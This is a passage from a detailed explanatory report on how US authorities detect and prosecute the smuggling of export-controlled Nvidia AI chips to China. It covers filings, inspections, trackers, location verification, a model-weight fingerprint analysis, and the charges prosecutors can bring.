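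Even when these checks fail to stop a sale, they leave a record of what the seller asked and when. But a careful smuggler can supply a real data centre's address and a plausible parent company, and a visit shows only what was in the building that day.

### Export filings

An exporter generally has to file an electronic record with the US government for such a shipment. The record lists the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the goods, their value and classification, and the licence or other basis for the export. BIS analysts search such records for suspicious shipments.

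A mismatch between documents can reveal a false entry. The filing may describe "computer parts" while the packing list shows GPU servers, or list a $20,000 value for a machine that cost $280,000. It may name a Malaysian company as the final recipient while customs records show the crates left for Hong Kong two days after they arrived.

An export filing can prove what the exporter told the government, and submitting a false one can be a crime wherever the goods end up. In October 2024, a court sentenced Iddris Ibrahim to six months of home confinement, two years' probation and a $4,000 fine for submitting false export documents in a case involving stolen vehicles, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*.

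When record checks miss a diversion, the paperwork usually looks normal. EconoTimes notes that in the Los Angeles case, the paperwork for shipments to Malaysia and Singapore appeared valid when the goods left. US export filings also don't cover sales where nothing is exported from the United States, such as when servers are shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia or resold inside Johor.

Even a suspicious filing can escape notice, because BIS analysts have had to search for it largely by hand. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes analysts using spreadsheets to search millions of shipping records, work that a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". Their software could not flag transactions by risk. One analyst looked at shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five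 years. The audit concerned Russia and Belarus in 2022 and 2023, but the staff and systems it describes are also used for much wider enforcement work.

### Bank reports

US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network without telling the customer. Since November 2023, the network and BIS have asked banks to mark reports about possible export violations with a special key term so investigators can find them. BIS also issued guidance to financial institutions in October 2024.

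A bank might report a property company that suddenly receives millions of dollars from China and pays a server dealer. The report gives investigators a lead, and they can then obtain the account records to use as evidence or to find money to freeze.

Banks usually cannot see what is in a shipment. If a Chinese buyer pays through a Malaysian company, the payment may look like ordinary trade to the US bank. If the bank notices only after several payments, the first servers may already be in China. Many odd payments have lawful explanations, so a bank's report of one does not establish that anyone broke the law.

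### Inspections abroad

BIS calls its visits to foreign buyers end-use checks. It makes them either before deciding whether to license a sale (a pre-licence check) or after delivery (a post-shipment verification).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, which ended that September. Only 54 took place before BIS granted a licence. BIS handled about 30,500 licence applications in the 2025 calendar year, or roughly 565 for every pre-licence check. These figures cover all kinds of controlled goods. A visit to New Matrix's registered address before BIS approved New Matrix would have revealed the empty shell that reporters later saw.

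Officers give each check one of three ratings:

- **Favourable:** the end user is using the goods as the licence and the EAR require.
- **Unfavourable:** there are signs of a violation, such as diversion to another user or place.
- **Unverified:** the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused access or nobody could find it.

An unfavourable rating from an inspection should start an investigation, but it does not prove that anyone broke the law. A favourable rating is less reliable than it seems, because BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both before a visit, which gives a dishonest company time to bring machines back or borrow some. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that inspectors saw non-working dummy servers after the real ones had gone to China. An officer who only counts boxes could mistake dummy servers for real ones, so it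 is better to check serial numbers and better still to switch the machines on.

The Russia audit recorded 676 checks over two years, with 544 favourable ratings, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. The 80 per cent favourable rate could mean that most buyers were honest, that officials chose the wrong shipments or that some companies staged the visits.

BIS often did too little with the results. According to the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, BIS staff opened no investigative lead for seven of the 38 unfavourable checks. They also left 15 parties with unverified checks off an internal watch list, and added one party 706 days after closing its check. For 111 of the 157 checks that auditors examined closely, the case system lacked supporting documents such as shipping records or evidence from the site. For seven checks, staff could not even find the officer's trip report.

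Checks in China had similar problems. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covered 642 post-shipment verifications in mainland China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, about one for every 14,600 exports. That ratio understates coverage of sensitive goods, because most exports need no licence.

The audit's more damaging findings were that BIS had left 99 of the 642 verifications open for months or years, and that its officers had never carried out 23 of them. Managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors. BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations, which called for regular monitoring of open checks and reports to the head of enforcement.

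### Phones, messages and trackers

Records and inspections can show where goods went but often not who knew about the diversion, which messages can reveal. Agents can copy a suspect's phone, laptop or email account with a warrant, and border officers can usually search a traveller's devices without one. If a suspect told a colleague in a message to name a Malaysian end user for servers already sold to a buyer in Shenzhen, that would be much better evidence of knowledge than a missing machine.

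Suspects can delete messages, use encrypted apps or keep their phones outside the United States. Short messages can also be ambiguous, especially in translation. For example, "Send them north" could mean to China or to a warehouse in northern Malaysia. Prosecutors can also lose evidence before trial. In one of the five chip cases EconoTimes reviewed, a court excluded key evidence.

Investigators may also track the goods themselves. Reuters reported in August 2025, citing unnamed people, that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers they thought likely to go to China. Agents had put some trackers in the packaging and others inside the servers.

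A tracker can show that a crate went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and then to Shenzhen, which contradicts a statement that Malaysia was the final destination, but it does not show who arranged the last leg. If smugglers repack the servers and leave the tracker in the old packaging, it will keep reporting from a Malaysian warehouse, and the servers will appear to be there still. Smugglers can also find the tracker, and its battery can run out. Location checks built into the chips would avoid some of these problems, because smugglers could not leave them behind with the packaging.

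### Informants and rewards

A warehouse worker who changes the labels or an accountant who sees the real invoices may know about a scheme long before an inspector does. Insiders can tell agents which shipment to stop and where to find the documents. But they may have taken part in the scheme, hold a grudge or be repeating gossip, so prosecutors need records that support their account. A bad tip can waste weeks of an agent's time or bring suspicion on an honest company.

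The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay for such tips through a reward programme at BIS and add protections for informants. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A House committee had approved a companion bill on 22 April, according to CongressDocket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The legislation was still pending in the House in June.

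Whistleblowers would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected if their original information led to a qualifying case, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), published on whistleblower.law by a law firm for whistleblowers. Under such a programme, someone who reported Cadence could have earned between $9.5 million and $28.5 million, based on the company's $95 million BIS penalty.

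The think tank IAPS supports the bill. Its paper *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* argues that the programme would probably pay for itself, because penalties would fund it and tips would lead to more penalties. The programme is modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's reward programme, which IAPS credits with helping to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade.

The comparison works best for large companies. A shell company may have almost no assets to pay a penalty, which would leave an informant's 30 per cent share worth nothing. An employee of a server maker or a large distributor would have much more to gain than a clerk at a front company. But those larger firms supply the front companies, so their employees may see the suspicious orders first.

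### How much BIS can check

In testimony to Congress in July 2026, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, said that BIS's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that its officials had more leads than they could handle. He asked for these increases:

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
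| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The 2026 budget is less than half the alleged value of the servers in the EarthMade case, and it must cover every controlled product, including aircraft parts and firearms. A former senior agent said in July 2025 that most BIS field offices had about 10 to 12 agents, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025).

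BIS has already expanded abroad. In June 2025 it had 12 export control officers overseas and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). A proposed amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) put the 2025 figure at 11. These officers carried out about 88 per cent of that fiscal year's checks, so each would have averaged roughly 135 to 147, and some covered several countries. At nearly three checks a week, plus travel and reports, an officer has little time to trace a buyer's ownership or test a hall full of servers.

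Even so, the number of checks is rising. BIS's officers conducted more than 1,400 in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the House Rules Committee, though that figure may not include checks by other officials. More officers would help with visits, but they would not fix the search software or make supervisors close old cases. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 but that the bureau still had no long-term workforce plan.

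### Can a seller police its customer's customer?

Chip companies argue that they cannot control what happens to their chips after several resales. A manufacturer may never have heard of the last buyer, and has no right to enter that buyer's building or read its bank statements. BIS guidance partly supports this argument, because it lets a seller rely on a customer's word when nothing looks wrong.

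Industry groups make a similar objection to monitoring chips after sale. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed location requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

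The opposing view is that a seller needs no power over the last buyer, because it can refuse to supply the first one. Nvidia put the Singaporean company Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, after the Commerce Department requested records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Sellers have reportedly refused to supply data centres that have Chinese tenants, which shows that they can also set conditions on what a customer does after the sale.

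Sellers can reasonably do more than they sometimes suggest. But they will know to refuse an order only if something looks wrong before the goods leave, and an order from an established dealer such as EarthMade may look normal. Better checks would first stop poorly disguised front companies and push smugglers towards real dealers and data centres. A manufacturer could respond by requiring dealers to name each end user and allow visits, and cutting off those that refuse.

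Stricter refusals also hurt honest buyers. Like a front company, a new cloud company in Manila has no purchasing history and may have an unfamiliar owner. If sellers reject every such buyer to be safe, large established companies will get the chips. Asking about power and cooling is fairer than judging a company by its age or nationality, because a genuine start-up can answer with a lease and an electricity contract.

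## Technical evidence of where chips are and what they trained

Invoices, inspections and messages depend on what people wrote down or let an official see. Chips also leave technical traces, some of which are harder to fake. A chip can respond to a server over the network or appear on a data centre's monitoring page. Its parts carry factory identifiers, and it can leave a numerical pattern in an AI model.

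To convict someone of an unlicensed export, prosecutors must show that a controlled chip went to a destination or buyer that required a licence, that nobody had obtained one, and that the defendant acted wilfully. Technical evidence mostly helps identify the chip and where it went.

### Timing a chip's reply

No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server quickly must be close to it. Location verification turns this into a test with three steps:

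1. A server at a known address, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The operator cannot prepare the answer in advance because the number is random, and the signature shows which chip replied. The delay then gives an upper limit on the distance:

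Maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. Radio and satellite laser links can be about 50% faster, so a cautious verifier would allow 150 kilometres per millisecond.

Suppose a company declares that its GB300 rack is in Johor, about 25 kilometres from the landmark in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore.

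| Round-trip time | Maximum distance by fibre | Maximum distance at the speed of light | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | No |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | No |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | No |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | Yes |

To pass the test with a chip in Shenzhen, a smuggler would need to extract the chip's secret key, which the hardware is designed to protect. A relay in Johor would not be enough, because the random number would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back.

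Slow replies are much less informative because cables rarely run straight, routers add delays, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 10 milliseconds, a chip in the next building could appear to be 1,000 kilometres away. A 40-millisecond reply might come from Shenzhen, or from Johor over a congested link. So the test is better at confirming that a chip is where its owner says than at proving that it has gone to China.

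An investigator can prove that a chip is in China only if the chip replies quickly to a landmark server nearby. A one-millisecond reply to a server in Hong Kong would put the chip within 150 kilometres, an area that contains only Hong Kong, Macau and part of Guangdong. Exporting a GB300 to any of these places requires a licence. Hanoi, by contrast, is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a landmark there could rule out a move across the border only if the chip replied in under a millisecond.

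A signed reply from inside China would be good evidence that a particular chip had reached a barred destination, and a series of dated replies could show roughly when it left Malaysia. Prosecutors would still need to find out who sent the chip and what they knew. The test would miss violations in which the chip does not move, such as a Johor company selling its servers to a Shenzhen-owned neighbour in the same building.

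### Nvidia's software

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The software relied partly on how long a chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers, and on security features that verified the chip's identity. Nvidia planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips, and customers would choose whether to install it. The company described it as a way for data centre operators to monitor the health and inventory of their GPUs.

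Optional reporting software helps honest operators show that they still have their chips, but smugglers will not install it. A seller also cannot treat a missing report as suspicious if most customers have never switched the software on. If every exported chip had to report, a missing report would be a reason to investigate, and the software would be much more useful for enforcement. However, some honest data centres keep their machines off the internet for security and would need another way to prove where their chips are.

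### What Congress may require

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make some form of verification compulsory. By July 2026, Senate negotiators planned to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. The defence bill is a convenient way to pass other legislation because Congress passes one every year.

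Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported on 9 December 2026 that the negotiated text, released the day before, included all three bills. Both chambers still had to vote on it. Another of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, as Faisal (2026) explains in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The third bill concerns chipmaking equipment.

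An August 2025 amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would have required every covered chip to have a mechanism that "permits location verification" before export. A later House version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is less demanding. It asks for a way to verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted, and the Commerce Secretary could accept any of these:

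- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another entity the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- another method that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

An exporter might therefore comply without any technical location check. The amendment also does not direct the Secretary to require hardware changes, a kill switch (which disables a chip remotely) or geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a set area). It covers data centre chips sent abroad but not those in the United States. Negotiators may have changed some of these terms in the December text.

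Under Huizenga's version, the Secretary would report to Congress within 210 days of the law taking effect, propose rules within 270 days and impose the requirement within a year. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, exporters might have until the end of 2027 to comply. The requirement would apply when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip, so chips already abroad would come under it only if they moved or changed hands. The Secretary would have up to two years to study stronger measures and another two to require any.

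Two provisions could help investigators more than the choice of method. The Secretary could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user, and could require anyone in the supply chain to provide this information. The final rule could also require a report whenever a mechanism showed signs of tampering or failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted country. If a company lied in such a report, prosecutors could use the false statement against it, much as they use false end-user certificates now.

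### Security, privacy and the opposite complaint

Any software that answers messages from outside a data centre can be attacked, and a flaw in it could affect the same chips at thousands of sites. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that kill switches and hidden access would help hackers and hostile governments, and said its chips had neither. China's internet regulator had summoned the company a few days earlier to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Some foreign customers may prefer Chinese chips if they suspect that American ones give the US government access.

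The objection is strong against remote shutdown but weaker against timing. A landmark needs only the chip's identity and the time it took to reply. Designers can restrict the software to that exchange, which usually places a chip within hundreds of kilometres without showing what it is computing. A central record of every chip's location and end user is a harder privacy problem, because anyone who stole a copy could learn where companies and governments keep their computing power. Under Huizenga's amendment, the Secretary must explain how the rules would work in countries with strict data laws, and must assess any new vulnerabilities before requiring stronger mechanisms.

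Other critics think the bill requires too little. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, a weakness BIS's own visits share. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case support the point. The post also criticises the deadlines, which were shorter in the 2025 bill. It quotes a March 2026 text that required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment replaced that phrase and tied the requirement to the Secretary's own recommendations, so a cautious Secretary could require very little.

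Timed replies are the best option on the list for connected data centres, because an auditor who visits twice a year cannot know what happened between visits. A sensible rule would use timed replies where possible, and inspections for sites that are offline or stop replying.

### Thirty-two chips on China Telecom's network

An outsider can sometimes identify chips without help from their maker or owner. In October 2026, the Israeli security firm Lava reported that 32 Nvidia B300 chips were connected to the network of China Telecom, a state-owned operator. Lava spotted them through monitoring systems, Liu writes in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*.

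Data centres run monitoring software that tracks each GPU's model, temperature and workload. If an operator leaves the monitoring page open to the internet, anyone who finds it can read the inventory and use the page's network address to identify the telecoms company that provides the connection.

Lava could not establish where the chips physically were, as Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports. The headline calls them illegal, but that depends on the missing location and on who held them. China Telecom also operates outside China, and other companies use its connections. There are at least three possibilities:

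- The chips were in China. In that case, they needed a licence.
- They were abroad, but a China Telecom subsidiary owned them. The headquarters test would have required a licence.
- They were abroad and belonged to an independent company that rented them out or merely used China Telecom's network. The arrangement could have been lawful. Thirty-two B300s would also fall far below the threshold in the remote-access rule that took effect the following month.

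Lava's finding helps to show that controlled chips were connected to a Chinese company's network, though the monitoring page could be wrong if its software is unreliable. The finding does not show that a particular export took place, who sold the chips or what anyone involved knew. An investigator could narrow down the location by measuring network delays from several servers to the same network address. If the monitoring page also displayed the GPUs' unique identifiers, Nvidia or a server maker might be able to name the first buyer.

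Nvidia responded that smuggling was "a drop in the bucket". The thirty-two chips don't show whether that is true, because Lava could see only systems that someone had left visible.

### A GB300 rack pledged for a loan

A server maker can normally match the serial numbers of a rack's parts to the customer who ordered it. If an investigator finds one of those numbers in a Chinese data centre, the maker's records may show where the rack was supposed to go. A smuggler can remove a serial number label, but the identifier that software reads from a GPU is harder to change.

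Bloomberg traced a GB300 rack to its maker in November 2026. The published accounts of the tracing describe financial records and do not mention serial numbers. A company called Shuoyao had pledged the rack as security for a $14 million loan, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). The site was a data centre in Shanghai linked to Alice Huang, an associate of Megaspeed. Shuoyao described its connections with Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

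The loan documents, filed in China, list the collateral as a GB300 NVL72. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) reports that a separate record lists a GB200 server, from the previous Blackwell generation, at the same facility and names the Taiwanese maker Gigabyte Technology. A borrower hiding a smuggled rack from export officials may still have to describe it accurately to a lender, which wants to know what it can seize if the loan is not repaid.

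顏 (2026) reports in *技嘉被點名！彭博追查輝達GB300流入中國 公司急重訊澄清* that Gigabyte issued a statement through the stock exchange on the evening of 29 November. The next day, Gigabyte said the rack was a sample it had shipped to Malaysia under licence in late 2025. Nobody has confirmed how the rack got from Malaysia to Shanghai, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026).

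It would help to know which government issued the licence. In late 2025, BIS was not enforcing any rule that required a licence just because chips were going to Malaysia, so Gigabyte may have meant a Taiwanese export permit. A US licence would probably have named the end user and set conditions, which investigators could compare with the rack's later movements. A Taiwanese permit would not show that BIS had reviewed the Malaysian recipient.

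The size of the loan is also odd. The Wall Street Journal's figures for ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia imply a cost of about $70,000 per GPU, or about $5 million for a 72-GPU rack. The lender may have accepted other security as well, or valued the rack at the much higher price that scarce, restricted machines can fetch in China. The borrower may also have exaggerated. Until someone inspects the machine or checks its serial numbers, the filing is stronger evidence that Shuoyao claimed to have a GB300 rack than that the rack was there.

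Even so, this is stronger evidence than Lava's. It identifies a specific controlled rack, a Chinese address, a company that claimed rights over the rack, and a maker that acknowledges shipping it to Malaysia. The main gap is how the rack got from the Malaysian recipient to Shuoyao. Prosecutors would need shipping records, payment records or a witness to identify who sent it on. Gigabyte's own liability would depend on whether it knew of the plan to send the rack on when it shipped it.

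### How a chip can leave a fingerprint in a model

An AI developer that never reveals where it trained a model may still publish the model. Will DePue examined such models in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which Unemployment Labs released on 12 November 2026, and concluded that six recent models from four Chinese companies were first trained on Blackwell GPUs. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) describes Unemployment Labs as a nonprofit led by DePue, a former OpenAI researcher.

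Before training, a developer fills a model's weights with random numbers. These come from a formula that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. A GPU runs many copies of the formula in parallel, as separate threads. The number of processor cores in the GPU affects which thread fills which weight.

Nvidia calls these cores streaming multiprocessors. The B200 and B300 have 148 in use, while the versions in GB200 and GB300 machines have 152. PyTorch, the software that most AI developers use, runs up to 2,048 threads on each core when it fills a large table of weights:

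- 148 cores × 2,048 = 303,104 threads
- 152 cores × 2,048 = 311,296 threads

Each thread fills one weight with its first random number, then skips ahead by the total number of threads and fills another with its second. With the same seed, the first 303,104 weights are identical on both chips. By then the 148-core chip has used all its threads, so weight 303,105 gets the first thread's second number. The 152-core chip still has unused threads, so the same weight gets the first number from one of those. Every weight from that point on differs between the chips.

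Training then adjusts the weights, but it doesn't completely erase their starting values. DePue generated possible sets of starting values and compared each with the published model. The set generated with the right seed and core count should faintly resemble the model across a very large number of weights, while a wrong set should match no better than chance.

### Six trillion attempts

The search covered roughly 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts (ways of arranging the random numbers among the weights), so some wrong combinations will look good by luck. Sigma is a unit for how far a result stands out from random variation. For a large number N of independent attempts, the best lucky result is at most about √(2 ln N) sigma. That gives 7.7 for 6 trillion, close to the 8 that Unemployment Labs expected.

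The strongest matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The figures can be this large because a model has so many weights. With 100 million weights, a correlation of only 0.01 between the starting values and the final weights (where 1 would be a perfect match) is enough to reach 100 sigma. Luck is therefore an implausible explanation for the matches, but a high sigma does not rule out a mistake in interpreting them.

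These are the six models, with Unemployment Labs' estimates of how many GPUs each training run needed:

| Model | Developer | Released in 2026 | Matching chips | Best estimate of GPUs | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June | B200 or B300 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
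| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot | November | GB200 or GB300 | None given | None given |

Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3 and may be a refined version of it, so the six models may come from only five original training runs.

DePue tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. One was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which the method matched to 152 cores. According to Nvidia's technical report, one phase of that model's training used the GB200. The result is encouraging, but a method with an error rate of nearly 12 per cent would still get all 24 right one time in 20.

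The method does not classify every new Chinese model as Blackwell. Earlier releases from the same four companies matched Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, as did the newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 on chips other than GPUs, and DePue found no Nvidia pattern in that model.

### How large the clusters may have been

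The cluster estimates use a standard approximation for training:

Operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token, or short piece of text. Unemployment Labs divided the total computation by the speed of the chips, assuming they ran at 35 per cent of their maximum speed for two to three months, or six to eight weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

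The approximation gives about 3.3 trillion trillion operations for DeepSeek's V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 35 per cent of an H800's 16-bit speed, that would take 2.6 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. DePue calculated that V3 was trained on 2,000 to 2,500 chips, and DeepSeek had disclosed 2,048.

The figures for the newer models are less certain, so their ranges are wide. A developer that trained for twice as long would have needed half as many GPUs. The ranges also assume that the models were trained on the same chips that created their starting values. At $70,000 per GPU, the largest cluster would have cost $150 million to $200 million, and all five together more than $500 million. A renter would have paid far less for a few months of use. All five best estimates exceed the threshold in the new remote-access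 rule, which took effect after these models came out.

### Limits of the fingerprint

The pattern shows how someone created a model's starting weights, which takes very little time compared with training. A developer could have created them on a few borrowed Blackwell chips and trained the model on other chips. DePue accepts that the evidence supports Blackwell training but does not prove it. Blackwell training is still plausible, since developers usually have little reason to create the weights on one type of chip and train on another. Similarly, the Hopper results do not prove that Alibaba or Zhipu trained without Blackwell chips.

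DePue identified one other possible source of the pattern, specially configured AMD hardware, which also needs a US licence for export to China. DePue ruled it out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considered it very unlikely for the other five models. DePue also reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips for V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

Anyone with the published weights and suitable computers can try to repeat DePue's analysis. That is an advantage over earlier claims about DeepSeek, which relied on unnamed sources. Nvidia called one of them, that dismantled GPUs had passed through phantom data centres, "far-fetched" (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Denies ‘Far-Fetched’ Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China’s DeepSeek*). No outside group is known to have repeated DePue's analysis yet, and commentators such as Owen have mainly pointed to the limits DePue stated.

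Developers can also defeat the method in future by creating the starting values on an ordinary processor or an older GPU, or by no longer publishing their weights. A US official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek would probably remove technical signs of American chips before its next release, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. If DeepSeek tried, it missed the sign this method detects, but it now knows what to look for. Many developers reveal nothing about their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no usable public sign of the training chips for more than 40 per cent of the models it studied.

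The analysis gives prosecutors useful evidence that a Chinese company had access to controlled chips, but it cannot show whether the company bought, borrowed or rented them, or in which country. Ferreira (2026) reports in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that US officials have accused Moonshot of both buying Blackwell systems and renting them abroad. The pattern in Kimi K3 is consistent with either. Renting was generally still lawful when Moonshot released the model.

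The fingerprint also cannot identify a supplier, but investigators can use it to decide where to look. A cluster of 2,000 GB300 GPUs would fill about 28 racks and need roughly 4 megawatts before cooling. Few data centres can install that much liquid-cooled equipment without leaving contracts, power bills and delivery records.

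## Bringing a case in the United States

When investigators trace a smuggled GB300 rack to its seller, the government can fine the company, prosecute the people responsible, or both. BIS brings the civil case, and the Justice Department brings the criminal one. The two cases differ most in what the government must prove about the seller's state of mind.

BIS sends the company a charging letter, which the company can contest before an administrative law judge. BIS has to show only that a violation is more likely than not. It does not have to prove intent, a rule that a federal appeals court accepted in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993) under the law that preceded ECRA. Most companies settle before a hearing.

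Prosecutors have to prove to a jury beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun sales, the Supreme Court held that this generally means the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, but didn't have to know which law forbade it. In 2011 a federal appeals court applied much the same test under the arms export law and upheld the conviction of John Roth, a Tennessee professor who had shared military drone research with foreign students.

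This is more than "knowledge" under the EAR, which concerns facts such as where the goods are going. Suppose a sales manager ships a GB300 rack without a licence to a German company that has a parent in Shenzhen:

| What the manager believed | Can BIS fine the seller? | Did the manager commit a crime under ECRA? |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer was German-owned, after a careless check | Yes | No |
| The parent was Chinese, but a sale within Europe needed no licence | Yes | Probably not, if the jury believes the manager |
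| The parent was Chinese and the sale needed a licence | Yes | Yes |

### What prosecutors have to prove

A chip case under ECRA has four main elements:

| Element | Usual evidence |
|---|---|
| The EAR control the chip | Invoices, packing lists, the maker's specifications and testimony from a BIS official |
| The defendant exported it, tried to, or helped someone else do so | Shipping records, payments and messages |
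| The export needed a licence and nobody had one | The rules in force on that date and a search of BIS's licence records |
| The defendant acted wilfully | False end users, changed labels, and messages about avoiding the rules |

The third element is usually the easiest to prove, because BIS keeps the licence records. The fourth is usually the hardest, since a defendant can admit sending the servers and still deny knowing it was illegal.

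Prosecutors can bring a case even if the goods were never delivered, because the U.S. Code's *Penalties*, section 4819 of title 50, covers attempts and conspiracies. It also covers people who cause or assist a violation, and those who buy, store or forward goods knowing that someone has broken the rules or is about to. A warehouse owner who never signs an export form can therefore commit the offence if the owner acts wilfully.

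A Department of Justice complaint (2025) against Benlin Yuan, a defendant in Houston, charges him with conspiracy under ECRA. It cites the EAR's general ban on exporting listed goods without a licence, the section that requires a licence for AI chips, and the Commerce Control List. The conspiracy charge lets prosecutors focus on what Yuan agreed to do, even if someone else handled the shipment.

Payment records can help identify the real customer. In the ALX Solutions case, prosecutors allege that the Singaporean and Malaysian firms named as recipients never paid the company, which is based near Los Angeles, for the goods. ALX instead received payments from Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024, according to the complaint quoted in The Washington Times (2025). Agents also allegedly found phone messages about sending chips through Malaysia to evade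 US export laws. If the messages are authentic, they are much better evidence of wilfulness than the payments, because they refer to the law.

### Why prosecutors add other charges

A single shipment can break several laws, and some of the other offences are easier to prove than an ECRA violation.

| Charge | What it covers | Maximum prison term per count |
|---|---|---|
| ECRA violation | Wilfully breaking the export rules, or attempting or conspiring to | 20 years |
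| Smuggling | Knowingly sending goods out of the country unlawfully, or handling them beforehand | 10 years |
| False export filing | Knowingly giving false information in an export record | 5 years |
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States | Agreeing to obstruct a government function by deceit | 5 years |
| Wire fraud | Using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deceit | 20 years |
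| Money laundering | Disguising criminal proceeds, or moving money across the border to promote certain crimes | 20 years |

The smuggling statute requires knowing or fraudulent conduct and does not use the word "wilfully". It also covers people who hide or sell goods before export, so it suits cases where warehouse workers change the labels. But it applies only to goods leaving the United States, so prosecutors could not use it for a server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, whereas ECRA covers reexports.

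A false filing is a crime even if the export did not need a licence. ECRA also prohibits false statements to the Commerce Department, but the separate false-filing offence gives prosecutors a less serious charge to offer in a plea agreement.

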